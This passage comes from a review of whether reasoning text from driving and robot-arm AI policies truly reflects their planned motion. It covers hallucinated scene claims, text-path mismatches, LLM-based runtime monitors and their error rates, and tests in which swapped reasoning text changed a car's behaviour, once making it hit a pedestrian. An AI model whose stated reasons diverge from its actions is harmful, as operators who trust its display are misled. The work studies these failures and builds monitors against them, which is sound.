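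A policy trained this way learns to write what an observer would write about a scene. It doesn't learn to report its own computation, because nobody knows what that computation is, so the training text can't describe it. If a policy had learned to swerve at the shadows of vases, training would still teach it to write "vase", because that is the word Gemini used in the training text.

### Tying the text to a decision

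NVIDIA found further problems in earlier driving datasets. Some traces contain advice such as "please be cautious", which fits almost any path. Others contain details such as sunny weather or a wide road, which explain very little. Some include events that had not yet happened when the driver acted, because the annotators had watched the whole clip.

The dataset behind *Alpamayo-R1*, called Chain of Causation, ties each trace to one moment and to what the car did next. The moment is usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour. A human annotator first watches the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever might matter, such as a stopped car or a red light. After making this list, the annotator watches the next six seconds and picks what the car did from seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, with at most one of each. The written trace may cite only things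 from the earlier list. People labelled or verified roughly a tenth of the 700,000 video segments, and GPT-5 labelled the rest by similar steps.

This procedure keeps future events out of the reasons, so a trace can't cite a pedestrian who hasn't appeared yet. But the annotators still know what the car did and have to guess why. Much also depends on convention. Under one quality rule, the trace for a car that stops in a queue at a red light should cite the stopped car in front and not the light, though the driver may well have been braking for the light.

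NVIDIA reports that structured traces scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones on a test of cause and effect. GPT-5 graded the traces and also did most of the labelling, but it agreed with human graders 92% of the time. The test measures the quality of the training text, and a policy can learn to write good traces without learning to move as they describe.

### A policy built to describe its next move

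Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, made transparency a training goal from the start. Their model of about 3 billion parameters controls an arm that pushes objects around a table. It outputs a single sequence containing a sentence about the next step and the tokens for the next movement. They trained it on a dataset with nearly 400,000 captions.

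Wulff and colleagues scored the sentences by how many words they shared with the recorded captions, and the movements by how close they came to the recorded movements. They did not score the sentences against the movements. A model could therefore do well on both scores and still describe a push to the left while pushing right, if its sentence errors and movement errors fell on different examples. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee that the description adheres to the executed trajectory".

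Writing the sentence often seemed to improve the predicted movements, as measured by their cosine similarity to the recorded ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The best version reached 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for a version that had the same pretraining but produced only movements. Even at 0.16, the predicted movements barely matched the demonstrator's.

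The team also tried producing the movement and the sentence in both orders. Similarity was 0.04 with the movement first and 0.01 with the sentence first, and the squared error was the same. The difference is small, but the order matters for a display because a sentence produced second can't have influenced the movement. It could still, in principle, describe the movement the model has already chosen.

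### Is the text true of the scene?

Yu and colleagues assembled DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5, each paired with the model's planned path. The model drove in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives. Annotators saw the trace and the video but not the planned path. They called a trace reliable if its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre it described was safe and the reason it gave plausibly justified the manoeuvre.

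Fifty of the 150 traces failed. Of these, 43 contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, seven described an unsafe manoeuvre and six were incoherent; six traces failed on two of these counts. In one typical case, the trace was about keeping distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

| What the trace describes | Reliable traces |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 |
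| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Searching for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 |

A trace can appear in two rows because it may describe both speed and steering. Traces were mostly right about plainly visible things, such as a car in front, but much less accurate when the model had to work out where a lane led or whether a gap was large enough. An operator would want the most help with those judgements, since a wrong lane change puts the car in another vehicle's path.

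The one-third failure rate doesn't estimate the rate on an ordinary commute, because Yu and colleagues chose scenes to cover as many kinds of driving as possible, which overrepresents unusual manoeuvres. The labels also come mostly from one annotator. A second annotator independently labelled ten of the traces and agreed on nine.

A much bleaker figure comes from Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, who ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%. This is the average of two scores, one for the objects in the trace and one for the manoeuvre. The object score is

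$$F_{\text{entity}} = \frac{|E(z)\cap E^{*}|}{|E(z)\cup E^{*}_{\text{near}}|}$$

where $E(z)$ is the set of things that the trace mentions, $E^{*}$ is the set of things present and $E^{*}_{\text{near}}$ is the set of those close enough to count. Suppose there is a car ahead, another car in the next lane and a person on the pavement. A trace that correctly mentions only the car ahead scores one third. But NVIDIA trained the model to mention only what affects the decision, so the score penalises it for doing what it was trained to do. The average object score was 35.3%.

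The same problem affects the paper's most alarming number, 94 cases of missed pedestrians among the 282 runs that could be checked. The method treated any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side as relevant, so somebody walking along the pavement behind the car would count as missed. Some of the 94 cases probably involved people the car needed to react to, but the method can't separate them from the rest.

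The hallucination rate is probably the more useful figure for an operator. It counts things the trace mentions that were not there, and it was 8.9%. Mentions of a vehicle ahead were correct 98.1% of the time, but mentions of crossing traffic were correct only 75.4% of the time. These figures rely on keyword matching and on automatic labels for cars, people, trailers and trams, so they would not include false claims about a traffic light or a lane marking. That may be part of why Yu and colleagues, who judged every claim by eye, found far more false ones.

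The traces were also unstable, changing in 88 of the 100 clips when only the random seed changed. Some of these changes may be harmless, since several descriptions of a scene can be true, but an operator would struggle to trust either reason if the trace switched between a cyclist and a speed bump.

A team that improves a model's driving can't assume that its reasoning traces have improved too. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, on 200 driving scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' traces differed in substance and whether each trace was true of the camera image. The researchers also measured how close each version's path came to the path a person had driven. The later version's path was often closer even when its trace was unchanged or worse.

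### Does the motion match the text?

A trace can describe the scene correctly and still not match the planned motion. Yu and colleagues took the 100 reliable traces and judged whether each planned path carried out the manoeuvre described. In 26 cases it didn't. For example, the car might keep its lane when the trace described a lane change, or only slow down when the trace described a stop. Only 74 of the original 150 pairs, about half, had both a reliable trace and a path that matched it.

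Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matched ones, at seven of 26 (27%) against two of 74 (3%). The annotators judged the safety of each path separately from the text. Nine unsafe paths is a small number, so the team also ran the model in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and picked out 15 unsafe paths that came with reliable text. Ten of those 15 didn't match their text.

Mayumu and colleagues found that mismatches between the trace and the path were mostly about speed. Whenever a trace mentioned keeping the lane or nudging to one side, the path did so. But the path failed to stop 37.9% of the time when the trace mentioned stopping, and failed to slow down 31% of the time when it mentioned slowing down. They suspect that the part of the network that generates the path handles sideways movement well but has no explicit way of committing to a speed. This would be the worst kind of error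 for an operator, who is least likely to brake after reading "stopping for the pedestrian".

The 37.9% is probably too high, though, because the test counted a stop only if the car was moving at less than half a metre per second at the end of its planned 6.4-second path. A car that brakes gently from 50 kilometres per hour, at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs about nine seconds to stop, so some of these cars may have been stopping as described. The paper also gives an average consistency of 48.3% across all runs and rates more than half of the runs as low. But it counts only 78 outright mismatches, so many of the low scores must have come from something else, perhaps text the keyword matching couldn't classify.

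Robot arm policies tend to write the right text but make the wrong motion. In one set of tests on tasks like those in its training data, Wu and colleagues' policy wrote the correct plan every time, and most failures came from the arm not carrying it out. They had trained planning and arm control together, but before the language model at the policy's core had seen any robot data, it could already produce sensible plans but could not control an arm.

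More training data may even widen the gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that a policy that has learned more kinds of motion has more ways to start one that belongs to a different plan.

### Training text and motion to agree

One response is to reward agreement between the trace and the planned path during training. *Alpamayo-R1* converts each planned path into simple movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the trace. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise, including when the software can't interpret the text.

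| What the team rewarded | Reasoning score (out of 5) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before this stage) | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning only | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 |

The middle row shows why it is risky to judge a display by how good its explanations sound. A language model scored the reasoning by comparing each trace with the annotated one. Training the driving model to raise this score taught it to write what a good annotator would have written about the scene, but its own paths matched the text less often than before. This made it more like the narrated robot, whose caption described what a competent robot would do.

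Rewarding consistency corrected this and reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 2.12 metres to 1.92. But training rewarded a consistency measure much like the one in the table, so human judges might see a smaller gain in consistency. The tests used a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters.

Foutter and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a trained critic called Pinocchio. This vision-language model, which has 4 billion parameters, checks the five links in a trace, from the camera image through the written reasons to the path. They trained it on 40,000 examples labeled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, including some they had deliberately corrupted. On 100 test traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the link.

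They then trained a driving planner on scenes from the United States, using the critic's verdicts as a reward, and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Before this training stage, 27.7% of traces passed all five checks. This rose to 43.4% when the team rewarded only accurate paths and to 61.4% when they added the critic. The planner trained with the critic matched the human driver slightly less closely, with an average error of 4.32 metres against 4.17.

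Compared with training for accuracy alone, training with the critic made its largest improvement in how often the scene description fitted the image, from 51.7% to 69.2%. A rival method scored higher on that check, at 76.9%, by rewarding traces that resembled the annotated ones. The critic did best on whether the path fitted the written justification, at 71.1% against the rival's 64.8%. Even with this training, more than a quarter of the paths didn't fit their justification.

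The new planner responded properly in both text and path in about five of the 66 scenes with artificial hazards, compared with about three for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues correctly describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only about two scenes. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so the tests would miss any mistakes that the critic had learned from Gemini to overlook.

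### Checking for mismatches while the car drives

Training reduces mismatches but doesn't remove them all, so Yu and colleagues built monitors to check for the rest while the car drives. A monitor sends the trace and the planned path to a judge, usually a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises a flag.

The most accurate version also tells the judge where the path lies relative to the lane. It takes the possible routes from a detailed map and picks the one that the path follows most closely:

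$$\text{route} = \arg\min_{j}\sum_{k=0}^{H} e_{k,j}^{2}$$

Here $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance between point $k$ of the path and the centre of route $j$. In the trash-bin example, the car moves from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, so the trace was accurate in describing a nudge to the left. The path still ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bends to the right.

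The table shows how this lane-aware monitor performed with four judges on the 100 reliable traces. The rule-based monitor in the first row has no judge and searches the text for set phrases.

| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching pairs wrongly flagged (of 74) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rule-based monitor) | 9 | 13 | 20 | 0.002 s |
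| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | 23 | 16 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large open model | 21 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 18 | not measured |
| Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities and no text | 23 | 22 | 38 | 0.10 s |

With Claude Opus 5.5, 21 of the 25 flags were right (a precision of 0.84) and the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches (a recall of 0.81). Its F1 score is therefore

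$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.84 \times 0.81}{0.84 + 0.81} \approx 0.82$$

Every judge scored higher with the lane information than without it.

The most accurate judges are too slow to check every plan. Alpamayo plans ten times a second, and DeepSeek's model could check only about one plan in 38. Jev is nearly fast enough, but it wrongly flags almost a third of the matching pairs. Yu and colleagues point out that successive plans overlap, so a monitor may not have to check each one.

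Even the best judge often flags safe driving. Of the 18 safe paths it flagged, 14 differed from their text, and the other four flags were errors. If ordinary driving produced flags at a similar rate, a warning light would come on so often that drivers would learn to ignore it. Requiring two flags in a row raised the Qwen judge's precision from 0.58 to 0.88, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 0.88 to 0.60.

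The monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths with every judge. Two simple safety monitors that ignored the text flagged at most four. One checked for unusual camera images and the other for road users within two seconds' reach. The text evidently carries some information about danger that those monitors lacked, though more sophisticated monitors might have done better without the text.

### Choosing a motion that matches the text

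Wu and colleagues go further than flagging a mismatch and try to replace the motion before the arm moves. After the policy has written its next step, their software works as follows:

1. The policy generates ten candidate motions for that step, each with its own random draw.
2. A simulator plays each one forward until the policy would write its next step.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, compares the simulated final image with the text and accepts or rejects the motion.
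4. The robot runs the first motion that GPT-4o accepts.

On familiar tasks, this raised the success rate to 94–97%, a gain of about 8 points. On new combinations of familiar skills, it beat earlier methods by up to 15 points. When the team changed the camera angle and the background, success fell to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next best method. The procedure took 347 milliseconds with ten candidates.

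The caption becomes a better forecast for an operator because the robot discards motions that would end differently. The display could also show the simulated final image that GPT-4o accepted, so that the operator could reject it.

The results depend on accurately predicting what each motion would do. The tests ran in simulation, and the software's predictions were close to perfect because it used copies of the same simulator. A physical robot would need a detailed virtual copy of its surroundings or a learned world model. World models tend to show success for motions that would fail, so a checker that relied on one would accept some of those motions. GPT-4o also makes mistakes about fine contact between the gripper and an object, and the method fails if none of the ten candidate motions would work.

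The procedure also does not check whether the text is correct. If the policy wrote that it should pick up the cream cheese when the instruction was to pick up the soup, the software would look for the motion that picked up the cream cheese most reliably.

### What a mismatch warning would catch

A display could turn on a warning light when the text and the planned motion disagree. There are four cases with the cup and the vase.

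| Caption | Planned motion | On the table | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Going left around the vase" | Straight ahead | A vase in the way | On, and the arm is about to hit the vase |
| "Going left around the vase" | Straight ahead | No vase | On, though the motion is fine |
| "Going left around the vase" | To the left | No vase | Off, with a false caption and a harmless detour |
| "Moving straight to the shelf" | Straight ahead | A glass vase in the way | Off, and the arm is about to hit the vase |

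The top two rows have the same warning but need different responses. The light shows that the caption or the motion is wrong, and the operator has to look at the table to find out which. In Yu and colleagues' data, 19 of the 26 mismatched paths were safe, so a car that braked hard at every mismatch would usually brake unnecessarily. They found that a stricter setting, which flags only the lowest score, was right 77% to 88% of the time but caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches. That setting might suit an automatic stop, while the ordinary one would suit a light that prompts the operator to look up.

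The case in the bottom row is the most dangerous because the policy has failed to detect the vase, and both the caption and the motion reflect that failure. Because moving straight ahead would be unsafe, Yu and colleagues removed traces like this by hand before testing the monitors, but nobody does this for a robot at work.

Reliable captions don't guarantee a safe motion either. Two of the nine unsafe paths in the main set matched reliable captions, as did five of the 15 in the hazardous scenes. For example, a car can change lanes as its caption describes but cut in too sharply.

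A monitor that has only the text and the path also can't detect some mismatches. "Keep distance" refers to the gap to another car, but Yu and colleagues' monitor receives no information about other cars. One judge flagged a safe path because the car sped up slightly. The same problem arises for a robot arm with "pick up the soup". The action chunk is a list of positions, so software can't tell whether the gripper is heading for the soup or the cream cheese without knowing where the can is. A camera could show which one the gripper had grasped once it closed. The robot could still put the cream cheese back at that point, but if it had grasped a glass, it might already have broken it.

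Text and motion can also agree without one causing the other. Researchers test for a causal link by replacing the text, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

A display needs information from outside the policy to detect the case in the bottom row. Mayumu and colleagues propose a separate, smaller vision-language model that would check the trace and the path, with fixed rules about safe distances as a fallback when that model is unsure. They have not tested the design. It would help with the glass vase only if the second model detected the vase when the policy missed it, and two models trained on similar images may well both miss it.

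## Reasoning traces: whether they cause the motion

In some runs, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on an empty road and drove on after researchers replaced its reasoning text. These runs are part of a larger set of intervention tests on driving models. Similar tests on a robot arm had more mixed results.

### Putting the model's own text back

Nguyen and colleagues tested three driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Before planning a path, ORION writes what the scene looks like, which objects matter and what the car should do. Alpamayo R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, write a single sentence. Their software replaces the model's text with other text, and the model then computes a path from the new text and the original images.

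Swapping the text could move the path for reasons unrelated to the new words. For example, a stray marker in the text might move it. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues passed each model's own text through the same software, put it back unchanged, and fixed the random noise, so the path should not have moved. It didn't move in 22 control runs with the two Alpamayo models. ORION's path moved by less than 2 millimetres at three seconds ahead, probably because of rounding in the graphics chip.

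### Text that agrees with the driving but doesn't steer it

Before swapping any text, Nguyen and colleagues scored how often the speed command in the text agreed with the car's planned speed. ORION's text agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 scored as low as 13%, when approaching a stopped car in its lane. On these scores, ORION would be the better model for a dashboard display.

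They then put new text into ORION on an empty city road, with nine different random seeds.

| Text in place of ORION's own | Average change in the distance planned for the next 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Its own text, put back | 0 |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
| A text that ORION once wrote while braking | −0.43 m |
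| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| The word "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |

The pedestrian text made ORION plan to go further. When the car drove with that text, it averaged 8.2 metres per second, compared with its usual 6.5. The text from the braking moment slowed the car, even though it described a clear road and included advice to maintain speed. Shuffling its words made almost no difference. Repeating the word "depicts", which Nguyen and colleagues chose because it appears in everything ORION wrote on that route, had about twice the effect of the real sentences.

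So ORION's path depends on features of its text such as length and particular words, but hardly at all on meaning. ORION would therefore have passed an intervention test that only checked whether changing the text changed the path. Its text and driving agree because both respond to the same images, which makes the text no better than a separate narrator's. Unfamiliar images can't explain the weak effect of meaning, since ORION's training data came from CARLA.

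### Text that moves the car

The meaning of the words affected the motion Alpamayo 1.5 planned. On the same empty road, a sentence about stopping for a stationary car in the lane shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 39 centimetres on average. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 35 centimetres, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 8 centimetres.

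These changes add up when the car drives along the altered paths. After 5.9 seconds with the stationary-car text, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal (95% interval 17.1 to 23.0), about a third of the route. With the pedestrian text, the shortfall was 14.9 metres. Putting the model's own text back changed the distance by 0.6 metres, with an interval that reached zero. The accelerating text made no clear difference over the whole drive, perhaps because the road was already open.

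The same braking sentences shortened Alpamayo R1's plans by only 4 to 7 centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded Alpamayo 1.5 for making its text and motion agree. That is plausible, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

The 20 metres is an upper bound on the effect, because CARLA's images were unfamiliar to both Alpamayo models. Their poor vision probably let the text influence the path more than better vision would have. Nguyen and colleagues expect the direction of the effect to hold on real roads, but not its size.

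They also tested only speed. When Manalu and colleagues edited steering words, Alpamayo 1.5 often turned the other way. An operator therefore has more reason to trust "slow down" in its text than "nudge left".

### How visible an obstacle must be

Nguyen and colleagues tested when the images override the text by putting an obstacle on the road and inserting text about accelerating because the road was clear. Without that text, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time.

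| Obstacle | Runs in which the car hit it |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override vision when an obstacle is hard to see and has no effect when it is obvious. The threshold lies somewhere between a pedestrian in the lane and a car that fills it. With four runs each, the difference between the two pedestrian positions could easily be due to chance. They didn't vary the obstacle's size, distance or contrast, all of which probably matter. In familiar images, the model might stop for the pedestrian too.

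Under Foutter and colleagues' strict definition, a car that stops for an obstacle even though its reasoning text describes a clear road is unfaithful, because the images still affect its path directly. Passengers would still prefer this car to one that followed the mistaken text and kept going.

### Corrected text on reconstructed roads

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, whose reconstructed drives should look more familiar to the model than CARLA. In one scene the model wrote that it would accelerate through a green light, but that light was for traffic going straight, and the car was turning left on a yellow arrow. With the text corrected, the model planned to stop. The closest of its six paths was then 2.0 metres on average from the human driver's path, down from 8.8 metres.

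To correct text at scale, they trained a separate model to predict, after each word, whether the finished sentence would be true and suitable. When the prediction fell below a threshold, their software changed the odds of the next word:

$$\pi'(w \mid s) \propto \pi(w \mid s)\,\exp\{\beta\,(g(s \oplus w) - \bar{g})\}$$

Here $s$ stands for the images and the sentence so far, and $\pi(w \mid s)$ is the policy's own probability of writing the word or word fragment $w$ next. $g(s \oplus w)$ is the predicted log-odds that the sentence will turn out correct if it continues with $w$, and $\bar{g}$ is the average of $g$ over the ten most likely candidates. The strength $\beta$ was 15 for driving. The policy was not changed.

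The share of sentences that an AI judge marked correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. Over all 888 drives, the crash rate fell slightly, from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. On the 300 hardest drives, it fell from 15.3% (46 drives) to 10.7% (32 drives).

Karnik and colleagues picked the 300 drives because the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the human's route, so rerunning them would probably have improved the results anyway. They also tried a simpler method on the same drives, in which the policy wrote four sentences and used the one with the highest predicted score. The crash rate with this method stayed at 15.3%, so rerunning the drives probably doesn't explain the drop.

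The correction also more than doubled the number of sentences about braking, from 2,701 to 6,066. The total speed the car lost just after these sentences nearly tripled, so the average loss per sentence rose by about a quarter. Most of the extra slowing came from more frequent sentences about braking, as one would expect if the sentences caused the car to brake.

### When the instruction and the text disagree

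A robot arm's policy usually receives both the operator's instruction and its own reasoning trace, and both name the object to handle. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the two. It uses DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new trace before each chunk of ten actions, on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks on a single table. All ten tasks are possible from the same starting view, so the camera can't reveal which one the operator wants.

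Their software made a text wrong by replacing every object name with another from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials in each of four conditions.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Right | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
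| Wrong | Right | 59.3% |

For the last row, the policy first wrote its reasoning text from the right instruction and the current image. The software discarded the actions and paired that text with the wrong instruction. Success rose by 47.8 points over the row above, with gains on all ten tasks, from 10 points (putting a wine bottle on a rack) to 87 (turning on the stove). The right goal appeared only in the reasoning text, so the text must have affected the motion.

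Before the run, Trinh and colleagues predicted in writing that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it fell 38 points short. The arm's motion probably still depends directly on the instruction. The conflict between the two texts may also reduce success, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Their control was weaker than the one for the driving models. They put the policy's own text back at only one moment, and this changed a component of the first action by as much as 0.024, while the largest movement in that action was 0.092. Their software had also inserted the markers around the text twice. The markers don't contain the name of any object, so they can't explain why the arm went back to the right task, but they may have changed the size of the recovery.

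The effect is largest where language alone sets the goal. In earlier runs with a correct instruction, naming the wrong objects in the reasoning text lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 and 4.7 on two other sets of LIBERO tasks, and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. LIBERO-Object has ten scenes with one task each, so a policy can probably learn from the layout which object to pick up. Real tables are more like LIBERO-Goal. An arm facing a cup, a vase and a shelf could do several things with them, and the text has more influence on which one it does.

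Trinh and colleagues also looked at five recorded attempts to turn on the stove in which the instruction was correct but the reasoning text was wrong. In the three that succeeded, the text named things that weren't on the table, such as a basket. In the two that failed, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table (one trace ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese"), and the arm reached for it.

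### When the instruction is already right

Karnik and colleagues got quite different results with the same policy. They kept the instruction correct, changed the lighting, textures and clutter in the LIBERO scenes, and ran 100 trials with each kind of text. The arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences are all small enough to be due to chance.

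The text affected the arm, but not according to its meaning. Replacing or removing it changed the gripper's commands in 19% to 27% of the affected action chunks. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", changed them less often than gibberish did. When the policy's own text mentioned grasping or releasing, the fingers moved that way 9% of the time, the opposite way 15% of the time and hardly at all otherwise. Many of the cases with little movement probably don't show a mismatch, since a gripper still travelling to the cup doesn't need to close yet, but the opposite movements are harder to explain. When the text was about releasing an object, the gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

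The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Karnik and colleagues' arm could do without the text because it always had the right instruction, while Trinh and colleagues built a case in which the arm needed the text. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, wrong object names lowered the success rate by about 8 points on average over the four LIBERO sets, which is close to the smallest drop that 100 trials can detect. Karnik and colleagues also read Trinh and colleagues' wider tests as showing that the arm's actions are sensitive to object names but not to word order or spatial terms. On this policy's screen, the object's name would be worth reading, but "releasing now" would tell the operator very little.

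### Earlier and indirect evidence

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea that a person could redirect a robot by editing its text. Before each action, the policy wrote out a plan, the current step, the next movement and the positions of objects. It succeeded 32% of the time on its hardest tasks, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. The researchers then let a person interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's text to fit the remark, and the policy used the new text for the next five steps. With these corrections, it succeeded 80% of the time.

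Two policies that wrote no text received the same remarks through their instructions and improved less, which suggests that the text helped. But the person had also supplied new information, and the experiment had no control that fed the policy's own text back to it. Zawalski and colleagues warned that the model could write one plan and carry out another.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, tried to put a number on the dependence. They cut the text off after $i$ of its $N$ parts, forced the policy to act at once, and compared that action $A_i$ with the action $A$ that followed the complete text:

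$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

They call this action faithfulness, and a higher score means that the action depends more on the missing text. The score takes little compute, but it doesn't measure whether the action changed in the way the text described. ORION would probably score well, since its path is so sensitive to the length of its text. A policy trained only on complete text may also act oddly when the text stops early, whatever the missing words were. The scores were notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning at all. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the model it was built from, which had learned to act without any text. If so, the policy can still compute much of its motion without the text.

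Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, corrupted the images instead of the text. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the camera images for 1,996 driving scenes and compared Alpamayo R1's output before and after. When the reasoning text changed, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres it moved when the text stayed the same. The measure appears to combine the gaps at all 64 points of the path, so the gap at a typical point would be about 2.7 metres when the text changed and half a metre when it stayed the same.

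This is a correlation, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj say. Fog that hides a lead vehicle can change the text and the path separately. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj ran the model with almost no text, its average error rose from 2.06 metres to 2.33. That suggests writing the text helps the model drive, but it doesn't show that the text is faithful.

A sudden change in the text could still serve as a warning, but the warning is weakest in the worst conditions. Under the heaviest noise, the path moved by 8.6 metres on average even when the text stayed exactly the same. The model kept writing fluent sentences about a clear lane, which gave no sign that its view had got worse.

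### Text that is out of date

Reasoning text is often out of date by the time the robot acts, because it takes time to generate, but all these tests treat it as current. Zawalski and colleagues' policy had to generate about 350 tokens per step, compared with seven for the same model without reasoning. When Duan and colleagues reproduced the policy on one graphics card, each step took about five seconds. According to *TacitVLA (2026)*, either each action waits for the text to finish, or a faster controller acts on text written for an earlier view of the scene.

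Reusing an old plan sometimes does little harm. Duan and colleagues found that only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next in a large set of robot recordings, so most of an old plan is still right. Their fastest version acts on the latest available text while new text is being generated, which cut the time per step to 0.7 seconds. Its average success rate was 77.5%, compared with 70.3% for the original slow policy. On LIBERO-Object, though, it succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 83% for a slower version that waited for its text. Duan and colleagues suspect that outdated descriptions of where the objects were interfered.

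The faithfulness score was also generally lower for the fastest version. If the score is valid, the motion depended less on the text when the text was older. An operator would then be reading a description of a scene that had already changed, with less reason to expect the arm to follow it. For example, if somebody moved the vase, the screen might still show "moving right of the vase" based on its old position. The display could show the age of each part of the text with almost no extra work.

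Text can also lag behind the motion when the policy writes new text for every plan. As Alpamayo 1.5 approached an obstacle, it tended to slow down early and then creep, while its text still contained commands to slow down. Nguyen and colleagues counted 921 cases with such a command at speeds between 2 and 4 metres per second, and the car's planned speed was steady in all but one. This timing problem accounts for much of Alpamayo 1.5's poor agreement score and explains how a model whose text does influence its motion could look worse than ORION.

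A driver who reads "slow down for the stopped car" while the car holds a steady speed may wrongly conclude that the brakes have failed. A monitor that only compared the text with the path would raise the same false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues' score counts holding speed as obeying a command to slow down, but only below 1 metre per second, when the car has nearly stopped. A display could use a more lenient rule that accounts for how much the car has already slowed.

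### Should the text steer?

If a developer lets the text influence the motion, mistakes in the text can affect the motion too, but text that has no influence on the motion can't be relied on to explain it. Nguyen and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, and both designs they tested are subject to it.

ORION is a good argument against letting a model's text control the car. As it approached a pedestrian in its lane, between half and three quarters of its texts mentioned things that weren't there, and about one in seven of the texts that the researchers read contradicted itself. A car that followed such text would be dangerous. Alpamayo 1.5's texts contain invented things less often, but one wrong sentence inserted by the researchers could make the car hit a pedestrian, when it otherwise always stopped. Nothing in the design prevents the model from generating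 the same sentence itself.

Reasoning text that steers the car is useful because people can check it and act on what they find. *More Than Meets the Eye? (2025)* argues that if a driving model's reasoning and planning are disconnected, people can't reliably verify that the car is safe. It therefore calls for models to pass a causal test as well as score well on planning. A low crash rate is evidence of safety on the kinds of road where the car earned it, whether or not anyone can read the reasons. It is weaker evidence on an unfamiliar road, where a wrong sentence on the screen might be the first sign of trouble, provided that the path depends on the sentence. Even for Alpamayo 1.5 that dependence is loose, since about a quarter of its accurate traces in Yu and colleagues' drives came with a path that didn't match them.

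To reduce the damage without cutting the text off, Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching invented obstacles before the text reaches the part of the network that plans the path, or limiting how much the text can affect safety-critical decisions. Karnik and colleagues' model does something like the first. It flagged 86% of the driving sentences that the judge marked wrong, and 10% of the correct ones. With a second AI judge, the catch rate was 71%. Correcting the text raised the computing time by about 81%, to more than two seconds per plan on a data-centre chip, which is far too slow for a car that replans ten times a second.

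Designers could limit the text's influence so that it could only make the car more cautious. A sentence describing the road as clear then could not stop the car from braking for a pedestrian. The rule would not help the car that got stuck on an empty street because it hallucinated speed bumps, but a stuck car is usually the lesser problem.

The balance probably differs between arms and cars. Zawalski and colleagues' arm could wait while a person typed a correction, so text that steers such an arm gives its operator both a warning and a way to fix the mistake. In a moving car, the next plan replaces the sentence before anyone can rewrite it. A driver who reads a wrong sentence can only brake or take the wheel, so the case for letting the text steer a car depends entirely on how much earlier the driver would notice the mistake.

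## Policies that act without a readable plan

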